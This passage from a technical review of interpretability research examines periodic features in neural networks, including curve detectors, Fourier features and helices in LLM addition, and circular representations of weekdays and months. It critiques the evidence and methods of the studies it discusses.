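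*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also groups directions, and compares its groups with single directions on the months of the year. It selects units that are active on at least 20 per cent of the occurrences of some month's name and on fewer than 1 per cent of other tokens. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it requires a list of month names, so it can't find a cycle that isn't known in advance.

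### The curve detectors

The most detailed test of blocks on a periodic feature used InceptionV1, an image classifier. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported that some of its neurons detect curves, each in its own range of orientations. Researchers later used a sparse autoencoder to find more detectors, which filled most of the gaps between the neurons, but each detector still covered only a narrow range of orientations. In June 2026, Fel and colleagues reported that a single block with 16 directions was active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole family.

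They then turned an artificial curve through 360 degrees and split the block's response into waves. This avoids the problems of order and range, because the angle supplies the order and a full turn is exactly one period. A wave of frequency 1 distinguishes all orientations. A wave of frequency 2 repeats every 180 degrees, and one of frequency 3 repeats every 120 degrees.

Since any response can be written as a sum of waves, finding some strength at frequencies 2 and 3 means little without a comparison. Fel and colleagues passed two artificial inputs through the same trained block. One contained only the wave of frequency 1. The other added random noise, independent at each orientation, with as much energy as the part of the real response outside that wave. These are the shares of the variation, in per cent:

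| Source | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own response to curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Recovered block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Frequency 1 only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frequency 1 plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The real shares at frequencies 2 and 3 are more than 300 times those from noise. The first artificial input also shows that the block does not create higher frequencies itself. The control supports Fel and colleagues' conclusion that the waves come from the network.

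But the control rules out only noise that jumps from one orientation to the next. Such noise spreads over 900 frequencies, so almost any smooth response would do better than it on this test. Suppose many neurons have evenly spaced preferred orientations θ₀, and each responds as ReLU(cos(θ − θ₀) − ½), so it is active over 120 degrees. Their combined response has 61 per cent of its variation at frequency 1, 30 per cent at frequency 2 and 8 per cent at frequency 3. A ring of ordinary local detectors therefore produces higher frequencies without encoding separate information in them.

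Fel and colleagues suggest that some curve neurons, which respond equally to a curve and its 180-degree rotation, depend on the wave of frequency 2. One could test this by removing that wave from the activations and checking whether those neurons lose their response while the others keep theirs.

### Tests with hidden answers

InceptionV1 was a convenient test because researchers already knew about its curve detectors. Fel and colleagues also built artificial data from 128 planted features, so that they could measure recovery against a known answer. Half the features were single directions and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and tori. Each data point was the sum of four features in a 128-dimensional space. On average, a single block explained 93 to 97 per cent of a planted feature's variance, depending on the version of the method. An ordinary sparse autoencoder explained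 about 53 per cent, even when scored with as many directions as each feature required.

The scoring used the planted answers to match each feature with a block, and Fel and colleagues reported every method at its best settings. The scores therefore measure whether the right block exists, but not whether an analyst would find it.

Engels and colleagues came closer to an automatic search. They scored each cluster of directions in GPT-2 on two properties of its two-dimensional plots:

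- *Separability* asks whether some rotation makes the two coordinates independent. On a circle no rotation does, because one coordinate always restricts the other to two values.
- The *mixture* test asks how many points fit inside a narrow band around a line. If many do, the plot may combine separate features that are rarely active together.

The circles for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 clusters. Combining the scores differently moved the months down to 105th. The ranking can shorten the search, but a person still has to recognise the circles among many other high-scoring clusters. Engels and colleagues had already identified these three by eye, and they say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable features.

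In a blind test, neither the analyst nor the algorithm is given the answer. Stephen Casper set one in 2023 by publishing two small trained networks and challenging readers to work out the rules used to label their training data. One network classified images of handwritten digits, and the other pairs of whole numbers. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published solutions to both. Contestants still knew what the inputs were and that there was a rule to find. A blind test for periodic structure should also include networks trained on smooth, non-periodic rules, so that it measures false discoveries as well as missed ones.

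### From readable to used

Structure that an analyst can find in a network may not affect its output. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, rank claims about features by the evidence they require. A successful probe supports only claims near the bottom of the ranking, and those near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. GPT-2, for example, represents the days of the week in a circle, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday.

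In larger models that could answer many of these questions, Engels and colleagues tested the circles by replacing the activation's position in the circle's plane with that of a different day or month. They set everything outside the plane to its average so that copies of the original day or month elsewhere in the activation could not influence the answer. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation, which shows that the plane carries enough information to drive the output. Testing whether the model needs the plane requires removing it and leaving the rest, as Nanda and colleagues did with the key frequencies in modular addition.

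Moving an activation from one day's position to another's would work even if the model had seven unrelated states that happened to lie on a circle. To distinguish such states from a continuous angle, the analyst has to test the positions in between. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations steadily round the weekday circle in an early layer of a language model. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, which suggests seven separate states more than a continuous angle. They also tested whether positions between two days encode the time of day. Moving along the circle hardly affected the hour the model predicted, but moving the same distance outside the circle, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, shifted it by one to two hours.

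Even an intervention that changes the answer may not show how the model calculates it. If a circle only encodes which month is in the question, changing the month will change the answer however the model does the sum. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports a case like this in Llama-3.1-8B, where the months lie on a circle at the model's input, but the model adds with a base-10 mechanism that it also uses for ordinary sums. The evidence is that transferring activations between prompts of the form a + b and questions about months changed the answers in predictable ways.

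## Periodic features in language models

Language models are trained to predict the next token (a word, number or fragment) in ordinary text, not to complete addition tables. They still develop periodic features for numbers, days and months. These features differ from those in small networks in where their periods come from and how the model uses them.

### Size and last digit

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary, non-modular addition. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.7 per cent of unseen questions correctly.

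Each transformer layer adds one contribution from attention and one from a two-layer network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Zhou and colleagues passed each contribution separately through the model's output weights, which gives a logit for every number from 0 to 520, and took the Fourier transform of the logits over those numbers. Some layers gave higher logits to all numbers close to the right answer, while others gave them to every even number or every number with the right last digit. The strongest high-frequency components had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

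All four periods describe the last digit. Any function of the last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it is a sum of waves that complete one to five cycles every ten numbers. These waves have periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. The model uses all of them except 3.33, which in the terms of modular addition means frequencies 1, 2, 4 and 5 with p = 10.

A wave with a period of 10 gives 98, 108 and 118 the same score, so telling them apart takes slower waves. Slow waves, however, barely separate neighbouring numbers. If 108 scores 1 on a wave with a period of 520, then 109 scores 0.99993, whereas on a wave with a period of 10 it scores 0.81. The slow waves therefore only have to narrow the answer to a small range, and the fast ones determine the number within it.

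To test this, Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the slow waves (periods above 10.4) or the fast ones from the outputs of every layer. Accuracy fell from 99.7 per cent to these values:

| Filtered outputs | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the answers were typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still right. Without fast waves in attention, they were wrong by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly works out the last digit. The claim about MLPs is well supported, but the claim about attention is less clear-cut. Removing the fast waves from both lowers accuracy by 73 percentage points, while the drops from removing them from each separately add up to only 23. The MLPs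 evidently supply much of the last digit when attention doesn't.

Zhou and colleagues found similar fast waves in Phi-2 (2023) and GPT-J (2021), with no extra training and only four worked examples in the prompt. They couldn't examine the internals of GPT-3.5 (2022) or GPT-4 (2023), but every error those models made was a multiple of 10. That is weak evidence for waves, since a person who forgets to carry also gets the last digit right and the tens wrong.

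### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined size and periodicity in one formula. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B (2023) and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of the time. The formula for the activation at the number a is

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

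C is a matrix fitted by linear regression. With only one period, the points would lie on a helix. For T = 10, the numbers 7 and 17 would be at the same angle, one full turn apart. With four periods, there are four circles that share one vertical axis.

They chose the first three periods from a Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations, and the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The transform's results depended on the range of numbers used, as leakage would suggest. The period of 2 stood out when they used 360 numbers but not when they used 361, an odd number, which a wave that repeats every two numbers can't divide into whole cycles.

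A good fit would not show that the model uses the helix, so they tested it by patching, which means replacing an activation during a run. GPT-J received a sum with the wrong first number, and they replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one. The scores below are the resulting increase in the right answer's logit, at the best layer for each method:

| Replacement | a + b | a − 23 | a ÷ 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 |
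|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial of degree 9 | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix recovered most of the effect and did better than principal components with the same number of dimensions. It also worked for numbers left out of the fit, while a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations entirely. For division, the helix did no better than a polynomial, which has no periodic part, so the model must also represent numbers in other ways.

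Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J computes the sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert this into logits. About 1 per cent of the neurons were enough to answer 80 per cent of the prompts. Replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved about three quarters of that performance.

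"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that models add a and b with the Clock algorithm, but it couldn't isolate the step that multiplies waves in a by waves in b. The helix for a + b at the last token could therefore come from the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm or another method. This helix also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which the paper suggests may use additional methods.

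GPT-J's addition errors give some independent evidence that it uses periodic features. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46 per cent were 10 too low and 28 per cent were 10 too high. A failure to carry would make answers that are 10 too low more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they were not more common in those cases. The logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the right answer have the next-highest logits.

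A model could in principle add numbers along a straight line, without circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers that explained 99.7 per cent of the variance along it, then added positions on the line. For sums below 100, this method got fewer than 20 per cent right, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J. A small error in position on a line gives the wrong sum. Circles with short periods reduce this problem because they place neighbouring numbers far apart.

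### Circles for days and months

The circles for days and months that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 by grouping the directions of a sparse autoencoder also appeared in Mistral 7B (2023). To find out whether models use them, they wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is":

| Model | Days (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 29 | 143 |
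| Mistral 7B (2023) | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

Llama 3 and Mistral can do many of the sums, although both fail when the same problem appears as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

In these two models, Engels and colleagues moved a day or month to another position on its circle. In early layers, this had nearly the same effect as replacing the whole activation. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the last token.

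They fitted these circles using labels, so the probe might have found a structure that the model doesn't use. But a plane from Mistral's sparse autoencoder at layer 8, found without labels, worked nearly as well. After the intervention on the days task, the original answer's logit was 2.01 below the new answer's, compared with 2.58 for the labelled probe. The autoencoder's plane also worked at layer 6, with a gap of 2.32, where the labelled probe from layer 8 had no effect. So the plane carries the day into the model's calculation, though the calculation itself may happen elsewhere.

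### The same circle from compression

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Lucas Prieto and colleagues, March 2026) shows that a network can represent the months in a circle without doing any arithmetic. The network receives a list showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage, compresses it to 1,000 numbers and reconstructs the list. Each word has one direction in this 1,000-dimensional space, and the directions overlap because there are more words than dimensions.

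When the directions for two words overlap, one word partly activates the other. This usually causes errors, but it helps when the two words tend to occur together. If a passage contains "December", a little extra activation for "Christmas" is often correct. The network therefore gives similar directions to words that appear in the same passages. January, for example, appears with December and February more often than with August. As a result, the twelve months, each with its own direction, end up in calendar order around a circle.

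Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved when this happens in word embeddings that depend only on how often words occur together. Suppose that, after allowing for how common each month is, the rate at which two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. The table of these rates is then circulant, so its patterns are sines and cosines of the time of year, for the same reason as in modular addition. If the rate falls exponentially with the interval, the wave with n turns per year has a strength proportional to

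1/(1 + σ²π²n²),

where σ measures how slowly the rate falls. The wave with one turn is the strongest, so the two leading components form a circle. Their predictions also matched the shapes inside a large language model.

Prieto and colleagues describe such a circle of months as made up of presence-coding features, which record whether each month is present. Value-coding features record a quantity that the network computes with, such as the cosine and sine of an angle. Modular addition needs value-coding features. Every pair of numbers occurs equally often in its table, so co-occurrence can't produce the circles. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on this task and found that it was 94 per cent accurate when they kept only the key frequencies in its embedding. Removing only those frequencies reduced its accuracy to 3 per cent.

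The two accounts predict different results for wider networks. If the circle of months comes from compression, it should fade as each month gets its own direction, but if the model uses it for arithmetic, it should remain at any width. Twelve artificial features correlated in a ring behaved as the compression account predicts. The network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions, in opposite pairs with 6 to 10, and at right angles with 12. The month circle also faded in wider networks trained on Wikipedia.

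The two explanations also differ on what should happen if the training text changes. If co-occurrence creates the circle, scrambling which months appear together should scramble their order, while a circle needed for calendar sums should keep its order as long as the sums stay the same. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, but the circle remained in embeddings of moderate size because many other words vary with the season and help determine each month's position. A fair test would have to scramble those words too.

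Patching doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because under either one, moving the activation would change the month that later layers use. The points between the days are more informative. Engels and colleagues found that the activation for "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggests a continuous angle. Gupta and colleagues (October 2026) reproduced this in Llama 3.1 8B, but adding a clock time moved a day's activation by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", greater uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre of the circle instead of round it towards the other day.

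These results fit presence coding, though they don't rule out arithmetic with angles. A network that adds modulo 113 is never trained on a number between 5 and 6 either, so nothing in its training gives that part of the circle a meaning. GPT-2 is better evidence because it has the circles but does no better than guessing at the sums, so that task can't be why the circles formed. A more capable model could still learn a circle from the statistics of text and then compute with it.

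### Adding months as numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B does calendar and clock arithmetic by rotating around a circle. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82 per cent of questions about months, 92 per cent about weekdays and 97 per cent about hours. At the last token, the starting month and the offset are both available before the MLP in layer 18, and the answer appears just after it. If the model found the answer by rotating around a circle of months, that circle should be visible there, but probes couldn't reliably find one at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

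The researchers found an ordinary sum at layer 18. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, which is 6 plus 8, the number of the month August. The model gave the copied sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both correspond to September. When the model had answered the original month question incorrectly, as with twenty months after October, 63 per cent of the transfers still produced the right sum. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

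The model represents the sum as waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Probes trained only on ordinary addition could change the model's answers to calendar questions, but only when the waves were made ten times their normal size, so other parts of the model probably also represented the sum.

Switching off just 28 neurons in this layer's MLP reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others left it at 86 per cent. Each of the 28 belongs to a group of neurons that share a single period. For the problem "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-5 group add up to a vector pointing to 2 on a circle numbered 0 to 4, because 22 mod 5 = 2. On their own circles, the period-10 group's outputs also point to 2, and the period-2 group's point to 0.

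These neurons may also supply the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Llama has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input after passing one of them through a smooth relative of ReLU. On calendar questions, one sum depends on the starting point a and the other on the offset b in about 17 of the 28 neurons. One period-5 neuron, for example, combines a signal for starting hours that are multiples of five with a signal for offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on. Such neurons multiply a function of a by a function of b without the indirect routes that ReLU networks need. In ordinary addition, though, both sums depend on both numbers, so the multiplication is harder to interpret.

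This is consistent with the patching results for Llama 3 and Mistral, since Llama 3 can still read the month from the circle before adding in base 10. Whether Mistral does the same is unknown.

### One shape, different operations

Tasks with the same circular geometry might also share a computation. Desai and Pendharkar (2026) tested this in *Artificial Unintelligence?* on two 2024 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their nine tasks involved moving one or two steps forwards or backwards through cycles such as weekdays, months, musical notes and letters of the alphabet.

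For each task that a model could do, the researchers used three wordings of the question to fit a linear map from the model's activations to the answer's position on a circle. A model passed if the map predicted the position on two new wordings better than 95 per cent of maps fitted to shuffled labels. Qwen passed on seven tasks and Llama on three. This shows that the answer's position can be read from the activations across wordings, but not that the activations form a circle. A stricter test would leave some days or months out of the fitting and test the map on those.

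They then searched a single layer for a circuit, the smallest set of neurons that preserved at least 80 per cent of the layer's contribution to the margin when its other neurons were off. Qwen had a circuit for each of the seven tasks, but only three circuits still met the threshold on new wordings. Circuits for different tasks shared few neurons. The median overlap was 0.122, so two circuits of 100 neurons each would have about 22 in common.

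Desai and Pendharkar tested whether one task could use another's computation. They ran a target task with the neurons of a source task's circuit switched off, then gave those neurons the activations they have in the source task at the matching point in its cycle. A restoration score of 1 means that this repaired all the damage, and 0 means that it repaired none. Across 42 ordered pairs of tasks in Qwen, activations from the same shift scored 0.651 higher than activations from a different shift (95 per cent confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838). For example, when the target task is to move one step forward through the months, activations from moving one step forward through the weekdays repair much more of the damage than activations from moving two steps back.

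A transplant therefore needs to carry the right operation as well as share a circle with the target. There is weaker evidence that tasks with matching operations share a computation. Matched activations beat the average of three controls by only 0.252. The differences from the three controls add up to 0.756, of which 0.651 comes from the different-shift control. The average advantage over the other two (activations from the opposite side of the cycle and randomly chosen neurons) is therefore only about 0.05, assuming that all the figures cover the same comparisons. Much of the 0.651 difference may come from wrong shifts pushing the target towards wrong answers rather than right shifts repairing it. A finer measure of how similarly two circuits move points round the circle had almost no correlation with how well the transplants worked (0.031).

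It is unclear whether the small overlap in Qwen conflicts with the 28 neurons that Llama reuses for every calendar task, because the studies differ too much to compare directly. Desai and Pendharkar searched for each task's smallest sufficient set, which can leave out shared neurons if others can replace them, and they used steps of at most two. In Llama they searched layer 14, well before the layer where *Arithmetic in the Wild* located the addition, and had only ten usable comparisons.

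### Compared with small networks

In a small network, the task determines which periods are possible, and the random starting weights largely determine which of them the network uses. But language models from different developers share the periods 2, 5 and 10. Zhou and colleagues found these periods in the number embeddings of several pre-trained models, but not in a GPT-2-XL trained from random weights on addition alone. That model reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2, trained in the same way, reached only 54 per cent, but with fixed embeddings from the pre-trained model it reached 100 per cent in all five runs.

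So the periods come from text, though exactly how is less certain. GPT-2 has a single token for each of these numbers, so it has to learn from how people use them that 15 and 25 end in the same digit. The theory of Karkada and colleagues suggests that if the rate at which two numbers occur together simply fell with the distance between them, the waves with the longest periods would be strongest and a period of 10 would not stand out. Peaks at 10, 5 and 2 would require numbers a multiple of ten apart to have unusually similar uses, as round prices and quantities might. One test would be to train a model on text with every number rewritten in base 12, which should move the peaks to periods such as 12, 6, 4 and 3.

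The second comparison, whether the model uses the circle to do arithmetic, comes out differently for numbers and calendars. The filtering and patching experiments show that models use the waves for numbers in addition, but alongside a representation of size, which a network for modular addition doesn't need. The calendar circle has the right period for modular addition, but the one model whose calculation researchers have traced in detail does the sum in base 10.

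These accounts also explain less of what the models do. For the transformer that adds modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues could check every possible input, and the network did better when they kept only the waves. GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B give fewer correct answers when only the identified neurons are kept. Many of Llama's additional errors are on sums of two large numbers, probably because the 28 identified neurons don't include those with long periods. Nobody has yet explained how Llama converts 14 into February. These studies examined activations only in models from 2024 or earlier with at most about 8 billion parameters, on sums short enough to answer in a single token.
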